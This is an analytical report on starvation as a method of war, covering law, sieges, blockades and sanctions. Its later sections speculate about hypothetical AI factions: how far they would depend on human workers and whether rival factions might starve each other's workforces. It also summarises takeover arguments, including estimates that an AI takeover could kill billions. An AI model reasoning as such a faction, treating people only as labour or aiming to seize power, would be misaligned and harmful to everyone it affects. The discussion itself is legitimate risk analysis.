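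Dannenbaum replies to the argument from necessity by comparing starvation with torture. Both turn people's bodily needs against their own loyalties, so that a hungry parent may no longer be able to put principles, or even family, first. Defenders of sieges point out that hunger works slowly, which gives the besieged time to surrender or leave, but Dannenbaum thinks the slowness is part of its cruelty. This is a good reason to want a strict ban, but it doesn't establish what the existing treaty means.

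His argument from the text is stronger. Article 54 prohibits denying food "to the civilian population or to the adverse Party", with an exception only for food that feeds soldiers alone. That exception would have little point if an army could destroy shared food whenever its real target was the soldiers. The Rome Statute also generally treats people as intending a result if they know it will follow in the ordinary course of events, and a commander who cuts off all food to half a million people knows that civilians will starve.

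A blockade that stops all food to the city would very probably be unlawful, because the fleet has to let relief through. It is much less certain that a court could convict the fleet's commander of the war crime of starvation, because the Rome Statute requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and to resolve ambiguity in favour of the accused.

Letting civilians leave would strengthen the commander's defence on the narrow reading by suggesting that the commander did not want them to starve. It would also remove shell-makers from the city without killing them. But Article 54 forbids destroying civilians' food to drive them away, so starving a city to empty it of workers would be legally risky too. In Dannenbaum's view, the people who stayed would still be civilians.

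A prosecutor might also struggle to identify a single criminal act. *Applying a Systems Lens to Starvation as a Method of Warfare* (Armed Groups and International Law, 2026) points out that bombing a pump, delaying permits and turning back convoys might each fall short of the crime but together cause starvation.

### How far the law covers sanctions

A legal guide by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières says that states must let impartial relief through in wartime, whether they call their policy a blockade, a siege or an embargo, and it allows no exception for military necessity. This rule is stricter than the one many governments accept, and Additional Protocol I itself makes relief operations subject to the agreement of the parties concerned.

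The law of war applies only during armed conflict, so the war crime of starvation cannot occur outside one. A state that forbids its own companies to sell wheat to a country at peace might still violate human rights law. Security Council sanctions are harder to challenge because the UN Charter gives them priority over most other treaties. In 2022 the Council exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in its sanctions.

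The law of war also protects food better than it protects the money to buy food. From April 1991, for example, Iraq could import wheat but could not legally sell oil to pay for it. Cutting off a country's export earnings during a war could therefore cause severe hunger even if food shipments were allowed through. It is doubtful whether this would count as depriving civilians of "objects indispensable to their survival".

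### The warrants over Gaza

On 21 November 2024, the International Criminal Court issued its first arrest warrants for the war crime of starvation, against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. *War crimes court issues warrants for Netanyahu and former Israeli defense minister* (Schifrin, 2024) reported that the court accused both men of intentionally depriving Gazans of food and of directing attacks against civilians. Judges can issue a warrant if they find "reasonable grounds" to believe the accusation, a much lower standard than conviction requires.

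Israel rejects the charges and denies that the court has jurisdiction. Netanyahu called the decision antisemitic, and Israel described it as an attack on democracies defending themselves against terrorism. Israel also denies starving Gazans and blames Hamas for diverting aid.

The Turkish state broadcaster TRT World reports in *ICC rejects Israel's appeal bid over arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Gallant* that in 2025 the court refused to withdraw the warrants while it considered Israel's challenge to its jurisdiction, and then refused to let Israel appeal that decision. Israel also argued that the war after 7 October 2023 was a new situation, which would have required the prosecutor to notify it again. TRT World's *ICC rejects Israel's bid to block Gaza probe* reports that the appeals judges disagreed. None of these rulings decided whether either man is guilty.

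The court has no police and relies on its members to make arrests. *Obligations, up in the Air?* (2026), a post on the blog Justice in Conflict, discusses whether several member states had a duty to arrest Netanyahu when he flew over them on his way to Washington in late July 2026. The same blog reported that states were leaving the court under American pressure. The United States had already sanctioned senior court officials.

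By November 2026 the leaders of China, Russia and the United States had agreed that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. That month a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the Gaza warrants were such an abuse. According to *中方回应国际刑事法院调查以总理* (孟, 2026), the spokesman did not answer directly, but said that the court should be objective and apply the same standards to everyone. Three of the Security Council's five permanent members now share the position on abuse of jurisdiction, and none of the three belongs to the court, so a trial looks unlikely while the accused stay away from states willing to arrest them.

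### The sieges in Sudan

Food-crisis monitors confirmed famine in both Gaza and parts of Sudan in 2025. According to UN News (2026), this was the first time their annual report had recorded two separate famines in one year.

In Sudan the army is fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group that besieged the Darfur city of El Fasher from 2024 until it captured the city in October 2025. In June 2025 an attack stopped a UN convoy bringing food there. Each side blamed the other.

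The International Criminal Court can investigate crimes in Darfur because the Security Council gave it that power in 2005. But Sudan has not joined the court or ratified the 2019 change, so prosecutors probably cannot charge anyone with the crime of starvation in this civil war. They could still bring other charges, such as murder, extermination or attacking civilians.

The Security Council could also impose sanctions or authorise aid deliveries across borders. But permanent members are often close allies of the countries using food as a weapon and obstruct open debate about it, according to Sam Vigersky, a former adviser to the US ambassador to the UN, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Agreed to Stop Using Food as a Weapon. It Hasn't*. The Security Council did debate hunger and conflict in August 2026, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked it to act on early warnings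 instead of waiting for monitors to confirm a famine. By then, basic food in Sudan cost almost 40 percent more than in February, according to allAfrica's *As Wars Spread, the Global Food System Unravels* (2026).

### Grain ships in the Black Sea

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian grain exports differ from a siege because many of the people they make hungrier live in other countries. The World Food Programme told the Council in August that grain shipments through the Bosporus were 40 percent lower than a year earlier. Attacks struck many ships in the grain corridor that October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Making of a Global Hunger Crisis*.

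Russia says it treats all ships bound for Ukrainian ports as "military cargo", the Indian magazine Down To Earth reported in October 2026. This is hard to reconcile with Rule 67 of the San Remo Manual, which generally forbids attacks on neutral merchant ships. The rule makes an exception for a ship that the attacker reasonably believes is carrying contraband, but a ship's destination is weak evidence of its cargo, and the exception applies only if the ship clearly refuses to stop after a warning.

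Russia could argue more plausibly that grain exports pay for Ukraine's war. The United States has long held that an army may attack industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, and its standard example is the Confederacy's cotton. Most other states accept attacks only on targets that contribute to military action itself. If export earnings were enough to justify an attack, almost any farm in a grain-exporting country could become a target.

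In an analysis for the Reiss Center on Law and Security (2023), Dannenbaum concluded that Russia's attacks on food and grain facilities in Ukrainian ports very likely broke the law. He was less certain about attacks on docks and cranes that also handle other cargo, because military use could make them lawful targets. The same legal tests apply to Ukraine's attacks on large grain terminals in the Russian port of Novorossiysk.

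The International Criminal Court could investigate attacks on Ukrainian ports because Ukraine joined it in January 2025. But Ukraine used a clause in the Rome Statute to exclude war crimes by its own citizens from the court's jurisdiction for seven years, and Russia is not a member, so the court probably cannot investigate the strikes on Novorossiysk.

### Counting attacks on food

Insecurity Insight, a group that tracks violence affecting aid and civilians, has counted more than 20,000 incidents of food-related violence in eight years, or about seven a day. They include 1,261 attacks on markets and 863 on food distribution, in which workers died (Townsend, 2026, *Hunger Increasingly Used as Weapon of War as ‘Food-Related Violence’ Surges*).

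Not all of these incidents are war crimes. Insecurity Insight's *Data and information on conflict affecting food insecurity methodology* (2023) explains that researchers use open sources and aid agency reports to record events that probably had a direct effect on producing or distributing food. They do not have to establish what the attacker intended, so a shell aimed at soldiers that hits a market can appear in the data alongside a deliberate attack on a bakery.

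The total is also a poor measure of how many people went hungry. A single order that keeps food out of a city for a year may produce fewer recorded incidents than a month of shelling near markets. Part of any increase over time may come from better detection, since Insecurity Insight's *Conflict and Hunger* describes working with an AI company to find more incidents and adding searches in French and Arabic.

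## When hunger has weakened an enemy and when it has not

Hunger alone did not make the government of Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union or Iraq stop fighting.

| | Germany, 1914–1919 | Britain, 1917–1918 | Occupied Soviet Union, 1941–1944 | Iraq, 1990–2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food imported** | About 20% of calories | 60–65% of calories | Northern cities relied on southern grain | About 70% |
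| **Attacker's aim** | Weaken Germany; later, secure a peace treaty | Make Britain ask for peace by August 1917 | Take the food for Germany | Free Kuwait, then disarm Iraq |
| **Who ate first** | Soldiers, then arms workers; farmers fed themselves | No strict order; bread never rationed | German troops; inside Leningrad, workers | Equal rations in government-held areas |
| **Substitutes** | Synthetic nitrogen, food from neutral neighbours, turnips | American wheat, war bread, fewer non-essential imports | Barter with villages, supplies across Lake Ladoga | Smuggling, then Oil-for-Food |
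| **Duration** | Almost 5 years | 21 months | About 3 years | Almost 13 years |
| **Deaths** | 424,000–800,000 civilians, from several wartime causes | Few from hunger | 3 million to just over 4 million in prison camps and Leningrad, most from hunger and its effects | Around 100,000 young children, from several causes; older people uncounted |
| **War production** | Steel down by a fifth, mainly for lack of workers | No clear loss | Down sharply in Leningrad, up in the Urals | No large war industry; banned weapons not rebuilt |
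| **Political result** | Armistice after military defeat | Britain fought on and gained an ally | Soviet Union fought on and won | Saddam stayed until the 2003 invasion |

Dependence on imported food was a poor predictor of starvation. Britain and Iraq each imported at least three times the share of their food that Germany did, yet neither seems to have suffered mass death from hunger. Both could still import food most of the time, while Germany lost most of its foreign suppliers and much of its own farm output. Hunger was deadliest in Leningrad and the prison camps, where people could neither leave nor get enough food from outside.

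In each case, a different step between lost imports and surrender failed. In Britain the first step failed, because grain kept arriving. German civilians did go hungry, and some rioted or went on strike, but the generals gave up because their army was losing. Iraq's food supply fell by about a third between 1991 and 1996, but Saddam did not give in. In Leningrad workers starved, but the Soviet Union could make tanks in the Urals, and Hitler would not have accepted a surrender anyway.

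Hunger came closest to working as coercion after the armistice of 1918. Germany, which by then could no longer resume the war, gave up its merchant fleet and a large sum in gold for the right to buy food.

### Who went short

German and Soviet officials openly ranked people by their usefulness. In Germany this largely protected soldiers and partly protected arms workers, while working-class children stopped growing normally. In Leningrad even a worker's larger ration was too small to live on.

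The largest group of victims in the four cases was Soviet prisoners of war. They had already left the Soviet war economy when they were captured, so starving them did that economy no further harm. It also deprived Germany of workers it soon needed.

Britain is a partial exception, because skilled workers' families seem to have lost the most calories at home. Iraq gave everyone the same ration and had few arms workers to protect. Leningrad is the only case where severe hunger clearly reached the workers who mattered most to the war, and even there shortages of electricity, coal and steel probably reduced output more than hunger did.

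When an attacker reduced its enemy's ability to fight, the most important shortage was usually of something other than food. Germany ran short of oil in 1918, and Saddam lost control of most of his oil revenue. In principle, an attacker could have cut off the oil or the revenue and still let food through, although Iraq also used that revenue to buy wheat.

### Japan and Biafra

Four cases are a very small sample, and in Japan, as in Germany, the blockade cut off both food and industrial materials. In March 1945, American bombers began Operation Starvation, mining the approaches to Japanese ports while submarines continued to attack Japanese shipping. Wikipedia's *Operation Starvation* says the bombers laid 12,135 mines, which sank or damaged 670 ships, and that traffic through the port of Kobe fell from 320,000 tons in March to 44,000 in July. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the mines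 cut off coal, oil and salt as well as food. It cites an estimate by the Strategic Bombing Survey, an official American study, that up to 7 million Japanese civilians might have starved if the war had lasted another year. Japan surrendered in August, before any such famine, so nobody knows whether hunger would have forced it to. Pape attributes the surrender to the threats of invasion and further atomic bombing. The commander of Japan's minesweepers thought that mining alone could have defeated the country if it had begun earlier, but a lack of fuel would have caused that defeat as much as a lack of food.

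Biafra, which declared independence from Nigeria in May 1967, is stronger evidence that a population can starve without its government giving in. Nigeria blocked commercial traffic by air and sea and cut off foreign payments. Pape says that nearly 2 million of Biafra's 12 million people starved to death, though any such total must be very rough. Biafrans kept fighting for two and a half years, until more than 180,000 Nigerian troops broke through at Christmas 1969 and cut the territory in half. Pape thinks the blockade helped Nigeria by making it harder for Biafra to buy weapons, but that starvation had little effect on the outcome. He may be too confident that starvation mattered so little. Visitors saw no sign of collapse a week before the end, and a hungry army might well hold its positions for years and then break suddenly.

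### Counting successful sanctions

Researchers have also looked for patterns in large collections of cases, but most of these cases are peacetime sanctions. The best-known collection, in the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. The researchers rate each case from 1 to 4 on how far the attacker got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much sanctions contributed, then multiply the two ratings. In the 1990 edition, a product of at least 9 counted as a success, so a case needed at least a 3 on both.

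Sanctions on white-ruled Rhodesia, for example, scored 4 for the result and 3 for the contribution, multiplied to give 12. Pape argues that a guerrilla war ended white rule and that sanctions had little effect on the economy for ten years. The disagreement is therefore about the second score, which depends on judgement. A 3 meant a "modest" contribution in the 1990 edition and a "substantial" one in the 2007 edition.

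Pape counted sanctions as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what was demanded, the concession came after sanctions had begun or been threatened, and no other explanation for it was more credible. Besides the 18 successes he attributed to force, he rejected eight because the target had made no meaningful concession and six because they were trade disputes, and he could not decide three. He also thought 30 of the 115 cases did not belong in the data. That left five successes in 85 cases, or 6 percent.

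Most of those five were over minor issues. In one, Canada agreed not to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, and in another, El Salvador agreed not to release three prisoners. Hufbauer and colleagues also find that modest demands succeed most often, in 51 percent of cases, compared with 30 percent for all other aims. Attempts to stop a smaller military campaign succeeded in only four of 19 cases.

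The two sides are much closer on sanctions against enemies than their overall success rates suggest. Hufbauer and colleagues report that sanctions achieved some success in 46 percent of cases against friendly countries but only 19 percent against adversaries. Nine cases against adversaries succeeded, and seven of these involved military force or the threat of it. Four of the seven come from the Second World War, which Hufbauer and colleagues count separately for two enemies and two aims. Only two of about 47 attempts succeeded without force or the threat of it, or roughly 4 percent, which is close to Pape's figure.

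Hufbauer and colleagues and Pape disagree more about whether greater economic damage helps sanctions succeed. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of national product and failed ones 1.6 percent, leaving out Iraq because its losses were so extreme. Of the eight cases with the highest costs in Pape's version of the data, which also left out Iraq, only Nepal was a clear success. Lesotho was undecided because South Africa had also used force. These two had lost the least of the eight. Pape found no statistically significant relationship between economic loss and success, but with so few successes his test could easily have missed a real one.

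Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the earlier study's data with a method suited to ranked outcomes and found that most of the relationships behind its policy advice were not statistically significant. That result is a good reason to distrust detailed rules for making sanctions work. The study's overall success rate has a different weakness, since it depends mainly on how the researchers judged each case. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that both supporters and sceptics of sanctions cite the study.

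For a wartime blockade, it is more useful to ask, as Elliott does, whether economic pressure contributed to the result. Pape deliberately set aside whether such pressure makes force more effective. He considered the blockade of Germany a failure as a sanction, because it did not make Germans force their government to surrender, but a success as economic warfare, because it contributed to Germany's military defeat. Hufbauer and colleagues similarly describe the role of sanctions in major wars as attrition. Neither study measures how much of that attrition came from hunger.

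### Why it is hard to learn from who won

The political scientist Alexander Downes studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found that governments target civilians, including by starvation, mainly in two situations. One is a long and costly war, in which a government becomes desperate to win and to reduce its own losses. The other is a war of conquest, in which it wants the enemy's land without the people.

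Downes uses Britain's blockade of Germany as his example of desperation. The timing fits only loosely, because Britain banned all German trade only seven months into the war. Germany's decision in January 1917 to sink ships without warning fits much better, because it followed more than two years of attrition. The Hunger Plan clearly belongs with the wars of conquest.

Desperation makes win rates misleading. In this invented example of 100 wars, attackers use starvation only when a war has become long:

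| Type of war (invented example) | Wars | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Short, without starvation | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| Long, without starvation | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Long, with starvation | 30 | 15 (50%) |

Attackers that used starvation won 50 percent of their wars, compared with 74 percent (52 of 70) for those that did not. Among long wars, however, attackers won more often with starvation than without it. This does not prove that starvation helped, because cutting off a country's food takes a strong navy or army, and strong countries tend to win anyway. The Allies in the First World War, for example, had richer economies than Germany and would have had an advantage even without a blockade.

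Researchers can adjust for the length of a war and the strength of each side, but wars differ in many other ways, and there are few large food blockades to compare. *It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?* (Cochran and Downes, 2010) distinguishes between targeting civilians to make their government surrender and targeting them to remove them from an area. The siege of Leningrad was closer to the second kind, so it should not count as failed coercion.

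The evidence about civilians is also rough. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of a book by Downes, criticises his estimate of 43 to 54 million noncombatant deaths in twentieth-century wars as imprecise and objects that he treats "civilian" and "noncombatant" as synonyms. It still accepts his basic point that states have deliberately targeted civilians. Pape's work has similar problems. He put German deaths from food shortages in the winter of 1917–18 at more than 500,000, above the 1928 study's total for the whole war, and he cited the discredited figure of 567,000 Iraqi child deaths, though his main argument doesn't depend on either number.

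Battles also make the effect of hunger hard to isolate, because they happen during blockades and have clear dates, while hunger builds up slowly. When economic and military pressure overlap, Pape usually credits whichever came shortly before the target gave in. This is reasonable for a sudden threat but biased against hunger. If underfed workers had been making fewer shells for two years and the army then lost a battle, by this rule he would credit the battle. Historians who credit the blockade for Germany's defeat can make the opposite mistake by assuming that hunger must have mattered because it came first.

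Comparisons within a country might show the effect of hunger more clearly than comparisons between whole wars. A researcher could compare output in similar factories in hungrier and better-fed towns, or desertion among soldiers whose families were getting different rations.

### Deaths under sanctions in 152 countries

Researchers have more data on whether sanctions kill people than on whether food blockades win wars. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, *The Lancet Global Health*, 2025) compares death rates in the same country with and without sanctions, using data from 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It adjusts for worldwide changes and for national differences such as income, schooling, democracy and war, and gives more weight to unsanctioned cases that resembled the sanctioned ones.

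Sanctions imposed by the United States or the European Union without the UN were associated with an estimated 564,258 deaths a year from 2012 to 2021, with a plausible range of 367,838 to 760,677. The central estimate is 3.6 percent of all deaths in the sanctioned countries. It is more than five times the number of people killed in battle each year, and close to some estimates of all deaths from war.

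The timing supports the view that sanctions caused at least some of these deaths. Mortality was not unusually high in the three years before sanctions began, and it rose as they continued. Economic sanctions raised infant mortality by about 6 percent in the first three years and about 10 percent from the seventh year on.

But governments often impose sanctions after a coup, a crackdown or the start of a war, and these can also raise death rates. Adjusting for war and democracy removes only part of this problem. Sanctions such as travel bans and arms embargoes were also linked to higher mortality in four of the seven age groups, though they should do little direct harm to public health. This may be because they coincided with economic sanctions, or because the crisis itself caused some of the deaths.

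To deal with this problem, Rodríguez and colleagues used countries' votes at the UN to predict sanctions. The United States and Europe are less likely to sanction countries that vote as they do. The method works only if voting differently from them is connected to health only through sanctions. The researchers acknowledge that countries that vote differently might also have worse economic policies, but say their results mostly held when they adjusted for this.

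The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a think tank, funded the study. Rodríguez also owns a consultancy and is an expert witness in litigation involving Venezuela, a country under American sanctions. These interests give other researchers a reason to check the work, and the data are public.

Rodríguez and colleagues found that UN sanctions had no statistically significant effect on mortality in any age group. This is compatible with the later surveys from Iraq, which found no large rise in child deaths. Rodríguez and colleagues warn that their result does not rule out substantial harm. They suggest that UN sanctions may do less damage because they receive more public scrutiny and because most recent ones were meant to spare civilians.

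Cutting off aid can also lead to deaths. A separate study of three decades of aid sanctions against poor countries, reported by Stanford (2025), estimated that sanctions lasting at least five years could cancel 64 percent of a country's progress in reducing maternal deaths and 26 percent of its progress in reducing deaths of children under five. Like the estimates of lost progress in Iraq, these figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the sanctions.

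Neither study isolates the effect of hunger, since sanctions can also reduce health budgets and supplies of medicine. But the deaths in the Lancet study follow an age pattern similar to that in wartime Germany. Children under five accounted for 51 percent of the deaths it attributed to sanctions between 1970 and 2021, and people aged under 15 or between 60 and 80 accounted for 77 percent. Most of these people were outside the labour force. Governments need not have planned this, because the very young and the old are the most likely to die when food or medicine runs short, even if everyone gets an equal share.

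## How far an AI faction would depend on human workers

An *AI faction* is a group of AI systems that shares aims, controls resources and is in conflict with another such group. Such factions are hypothetical, since no AI system today controls a territory, a workforce or a war economy. The best starting point for estimating how much they would depend on human workers is the physical work that people now do to keep AI systems running.

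### What people do for AI systems

AI systems run on chips in data centres. To keep those chips working and to make more of them, people:

- mine quartz, copper and other minerals;
- turn quartz into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips;
- build data centres, factories and power stations;
- keep electricity flowing;
- repair machines, cables and buildings;
- move parts and fuel by ship, lorry and train;
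- grow and deliver food for all these workers and their families.

Software doesn't eat, so hunger could weaken an AI faction only through the people who work for it.

Nobody seems to have counted the workers an AI faction would need. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organization METR, guesses that today's systems need tens of millions. She gave that figure in a 2026 debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk* (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*). It is unclear whether she included farmers.

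### What robots could do in 2026

The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025. Factories added more than 600,000 that year. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a movement at a fixed spot, and people still set them up, bring them parts and repair them.

Humanoid robots are meant to take over some of this remaining work. Market researchers disagree about how many shipped in the first half of 2026 and what buyers used them for. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports the highest of three counts, from the research company IDC. The others come from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026).

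| Count | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Use |
|---|---|---|
| IDC | Close to 25,000 | About 30% in real-world work; the rest in labs, schools, exhibitions and data collection |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | 13% in manufacturing, 5% in warehousing and logistics; over 60% in entertainment, data production and research |
| TechNode | About 19,100 | Over 70% "industrial and commercial" |

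TechNode's category is broad enough to include robots that greet customers or perform at shows. Based on Counterpoint's breakdown, about 4,000 of the new humanoids went to factories and warehouses.

Humanoid robots that do real work usually do a single task. Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, which Sellers considers a small volume for a large distribution centre.

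A robot can be faster than a person at a single repetitive job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot that tapped holes in a seat-belt part in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker took 18. But robots are often slower. The Chinese company UBTech told the *Financial Times* that its Walker S2 robot is 30 to 50 percent as productive as a worker, and a person has to change the robot's hands between tasks (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*).

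City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports on about a dozen humanoid robots at a Chinese bearing factory. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. The robots succeed more than 98 percent of the time, but at one part every 40 seconds, a 2 percent failure rate would mean almost two failures an hour per robot for somebody to sort out. In a year, the robots ran for around 1,000 hours and handled over 60,000 parts. If those hours are a total for all the robots, as the number of parts suggests, each robot did about two weeks' work.

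Robots do worse in places they have not seen before. Figure says that in its own test, its humanoids completed 56 percent of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Even at the higher rate, a repair crew would fail almost half the time and could not keep a power station running.

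Robots also create work for people. According to ABI Research's *US Robot Import Ban*, most robotics projects fail while companies are installing the machines or expanding their use, and there are too few engineers to help.

Forecasts for humanoid robots differ widely. Gartner (2026) predicted in January that fewer than 20 companies would have humanoids in regular production use through 2028. IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 by 2030. In October Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year. His target for one company is higher than IDC's 2030 figure for the whole industry.

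### Cotra's test

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) asks what would happen if every human suddenly died. AI systems would be *self-sufficient* if they and their machines could go on making copies of themselves indefinitely. They would have to repair their power supply and buildings just to avoid shutting down. To grow, they would also have to mine materials, make chips and build new power stations. Cotra says AI systems clearly can't do all this today.

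The test depends on what machines are doing as well as what they could do. An AI system might be capable of running every power station, but if the people still running them all died, it might not be able to build robots and take over the work in time. Cotra expects only a short gap between machines being able to do such work and doing it, because AI companies and their suppliers would want to automate as soon as they could. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

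In January 2026 she thought AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would be within ten. According to Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, she expects AI to outperform the best human experts by the early 2030s at any task people can do remotely on a computer, and thinks physical automation could follow within a year or two.

Her forecast assumes that poor software limits humanoid robots more than poor hardware does. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful, and manufacturers already know how to build them. She also thinks very advanced AI might skip robots and design microscopic, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, so this part of her case is much more speculative.

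### Lee's reply

Lee thinks the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years is less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee also thinks robot bodies are a serious problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not an economical replacement. Even after someone builds a humanoid with all of a person's abilities, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce at least 100 million that are cheap and easy to repair. He points to small delivery robots, which seemed to work well six years ago but are still not everywhere.

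Lee also raises *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that workers have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these skills because automating them is profitable, or that AI will become so good at learning that it can work them out by trial and error. Lee is not sure automating them would be profitable, because if people are not what limits a chip factory's output, replacing them saves only their wages.

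An AI faction's need for human workers would depend heavily on how fast robot production grows. Suppose the faction needed 10 million robots, each as useful as a person, and none ever wore out. At a constant 750,000 a year, manufacturers would need more than 13 years to build them. If output started at 750,000 in 2030 and doubled every year, they would pass 10 million in 2033. Cotra would be willing to extrapolate such a trend once robot bodies were good enough. Lee accepts that manufacturing growth can be predictable, but he doesn't think reliability is. Ten years ago Waymo's self-driving software could handle 99 percent of situations, but it proved very hard to predict how long the last 1 percent would take.

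The evidence from 2026 supports Lee on what robots can do and Cotra on how fast their numbers are growing. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of even mediocre humanoids would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments in the first half of the year were about four times those of a year earlier by TechNode's count, and more than five times by IDC's. But if most of the robots are in labs and showrooms, as IDC and Counterpoint report, the increase mainly reflects investors' and researchers' hopes. Factories buying thousands more after trying a few would be better evidence for Cotra. According to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile*, carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten.

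### Three stages of dependence

An AI faction's dependence on people could pass through three stages.

| Stage | If all human workers stopped | People the faction would need to feed |
|---|---|---|
| Full dependence | Work stops in every sector | Probably tens of millions, plus their families |
| A few essential tasks | Most machines run until something breaks or runs out | Perhaps thousands, perhaps millions |
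| No dependence | The faction maintains itself and grows | None |

AI systems are in the first stage now. In a later article in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major sector would still reduce its output to zero. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent without tractors and combine harvesters, but without people those machines would sit idle.

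Cotra uses *adequacy* for the point at which machines can first produce something in a sector without human workers. Losing the workers at that point would still be a catastrophe for output. An AI faction that could survive without them at a tenth of its former output might therefore still lose a war to an enemy that had kept its workers.

In the middle stage, a faction can depend on people much more than its spending on them suggests. Suppose a chip factory has 100 machines and spends 0.5 percent of its budget on the technicians who repair them. Each machine breaks down at random, on average once every 50 days. If the technicians leave, about 37 machines will still be working after 50 days and about 14 after 100 days, a loss of about 86 percent of the factory's capacity. Wages depend on what it costs to hire another technician, so they don't show how much the factory would lose if it had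 none.

The factory could reduce the damage by storing spare machines or moving technicians from less important plants, much as blockaded countries reserved scarce materials for essential uses. AI could also guide untrained people through repairs. Cotra imagines workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, doing physical jobs while AI supplies the expertise. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. AI guidance would make individual workers easier to replace, but the faction would still need someone to do the job.

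### Why the middle stage might last

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because this is usually cheaper than building a machine that can do everything. For example, a fixed robot can do most of the work if someone puts a box of parts next to it. The remaining tasks are also scattered, so a faction that needs a mineral from Chile needs someone at that particular mine. Cotra suggested that a few thousand people might be enough to support a large AI population. Lee disagreed and thought the number could be in the millions or higher, though he wasn't sure.

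It may also be hard to tell when the stage is over. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which people still do scattered tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are. A company could find out by sending everyone home, but it would have no reason to take the risk.

If Cotra is right, though, this dependence on human workers could be brief. She expects AI to take over AI research first and then learn physical skills from far less data than it needs today. A faction that feared losing its workers might also pay for automation that no ordinary company would think worthwhile. But war could cut the faction off from the parts it needed. Chinese manufacturers built about 95 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in early 2026, by IDC's count, so a faction without access to Chinese factories would have to build its own robot industry almost from scratch.

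### What happens to people who are no longer needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People also influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but these methods lose much of their force if AI can do the work. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer doesn't need the strikers. Competition between companies and between states could be enough to cause this, even if no AI system seizes power.

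In the worst case they describe, people can no longer afford necessities even though the economy is rich, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and the supply chains that serve people break down. In Sen's terms, people would lose their *food entitlement* along with their wages, even if farms could still grow enough for everyone.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and therefore depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports only part of their argument. Iraq lived on oil revenue, yet under sanctions Saddam Hussein's government gave everyone in its territory a ration because it still needed their obedience. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this motive but reply that AI could also replace the police and soldiers who now make governments wary of their own people.

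Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners is a closer match. Germany raised their rations only when it needed their labour, and many kept dying even then. Being needed for work gave them some protection, but much less than a government that valued their lives would have given them.

In the middle stage, a faction that cared only about its own survival would have reason to feed its repair technicians and the farmers who supplied them. It would have no reason to feed anyone else unless it feared a revolt or the technicians refused to work while their relatives went hungry.

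## Whether rival AI factions could use hunger against each other

No AI faction exists, so there is no evidence about how one would fight. Researchers have debated how many people would survive if AI systems seized power, and whether fighting among those systems would kill the survivors. None of them seems to have discussed starving a rival's workers as a method of war, so any application of food blockade theory to AI factions has to be inferred from their arguments and from history.

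### How conflict between AI systems might kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argued that AI systems with no concern for people would kill them because living things contain energy that machines could use and because surviving humans might build a competing AI. In a comment on the essay, the AI-safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that he thought an AI takeover was reasonably likely to kill billions of people, but put the chance at about 50 percent, not 99.

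Christiano's main reason was that the machines would give up very little by sparing people. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay their industrial growth by about a month, and that killing everyone would gain them between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a faint concern for people could outweigh that gain.

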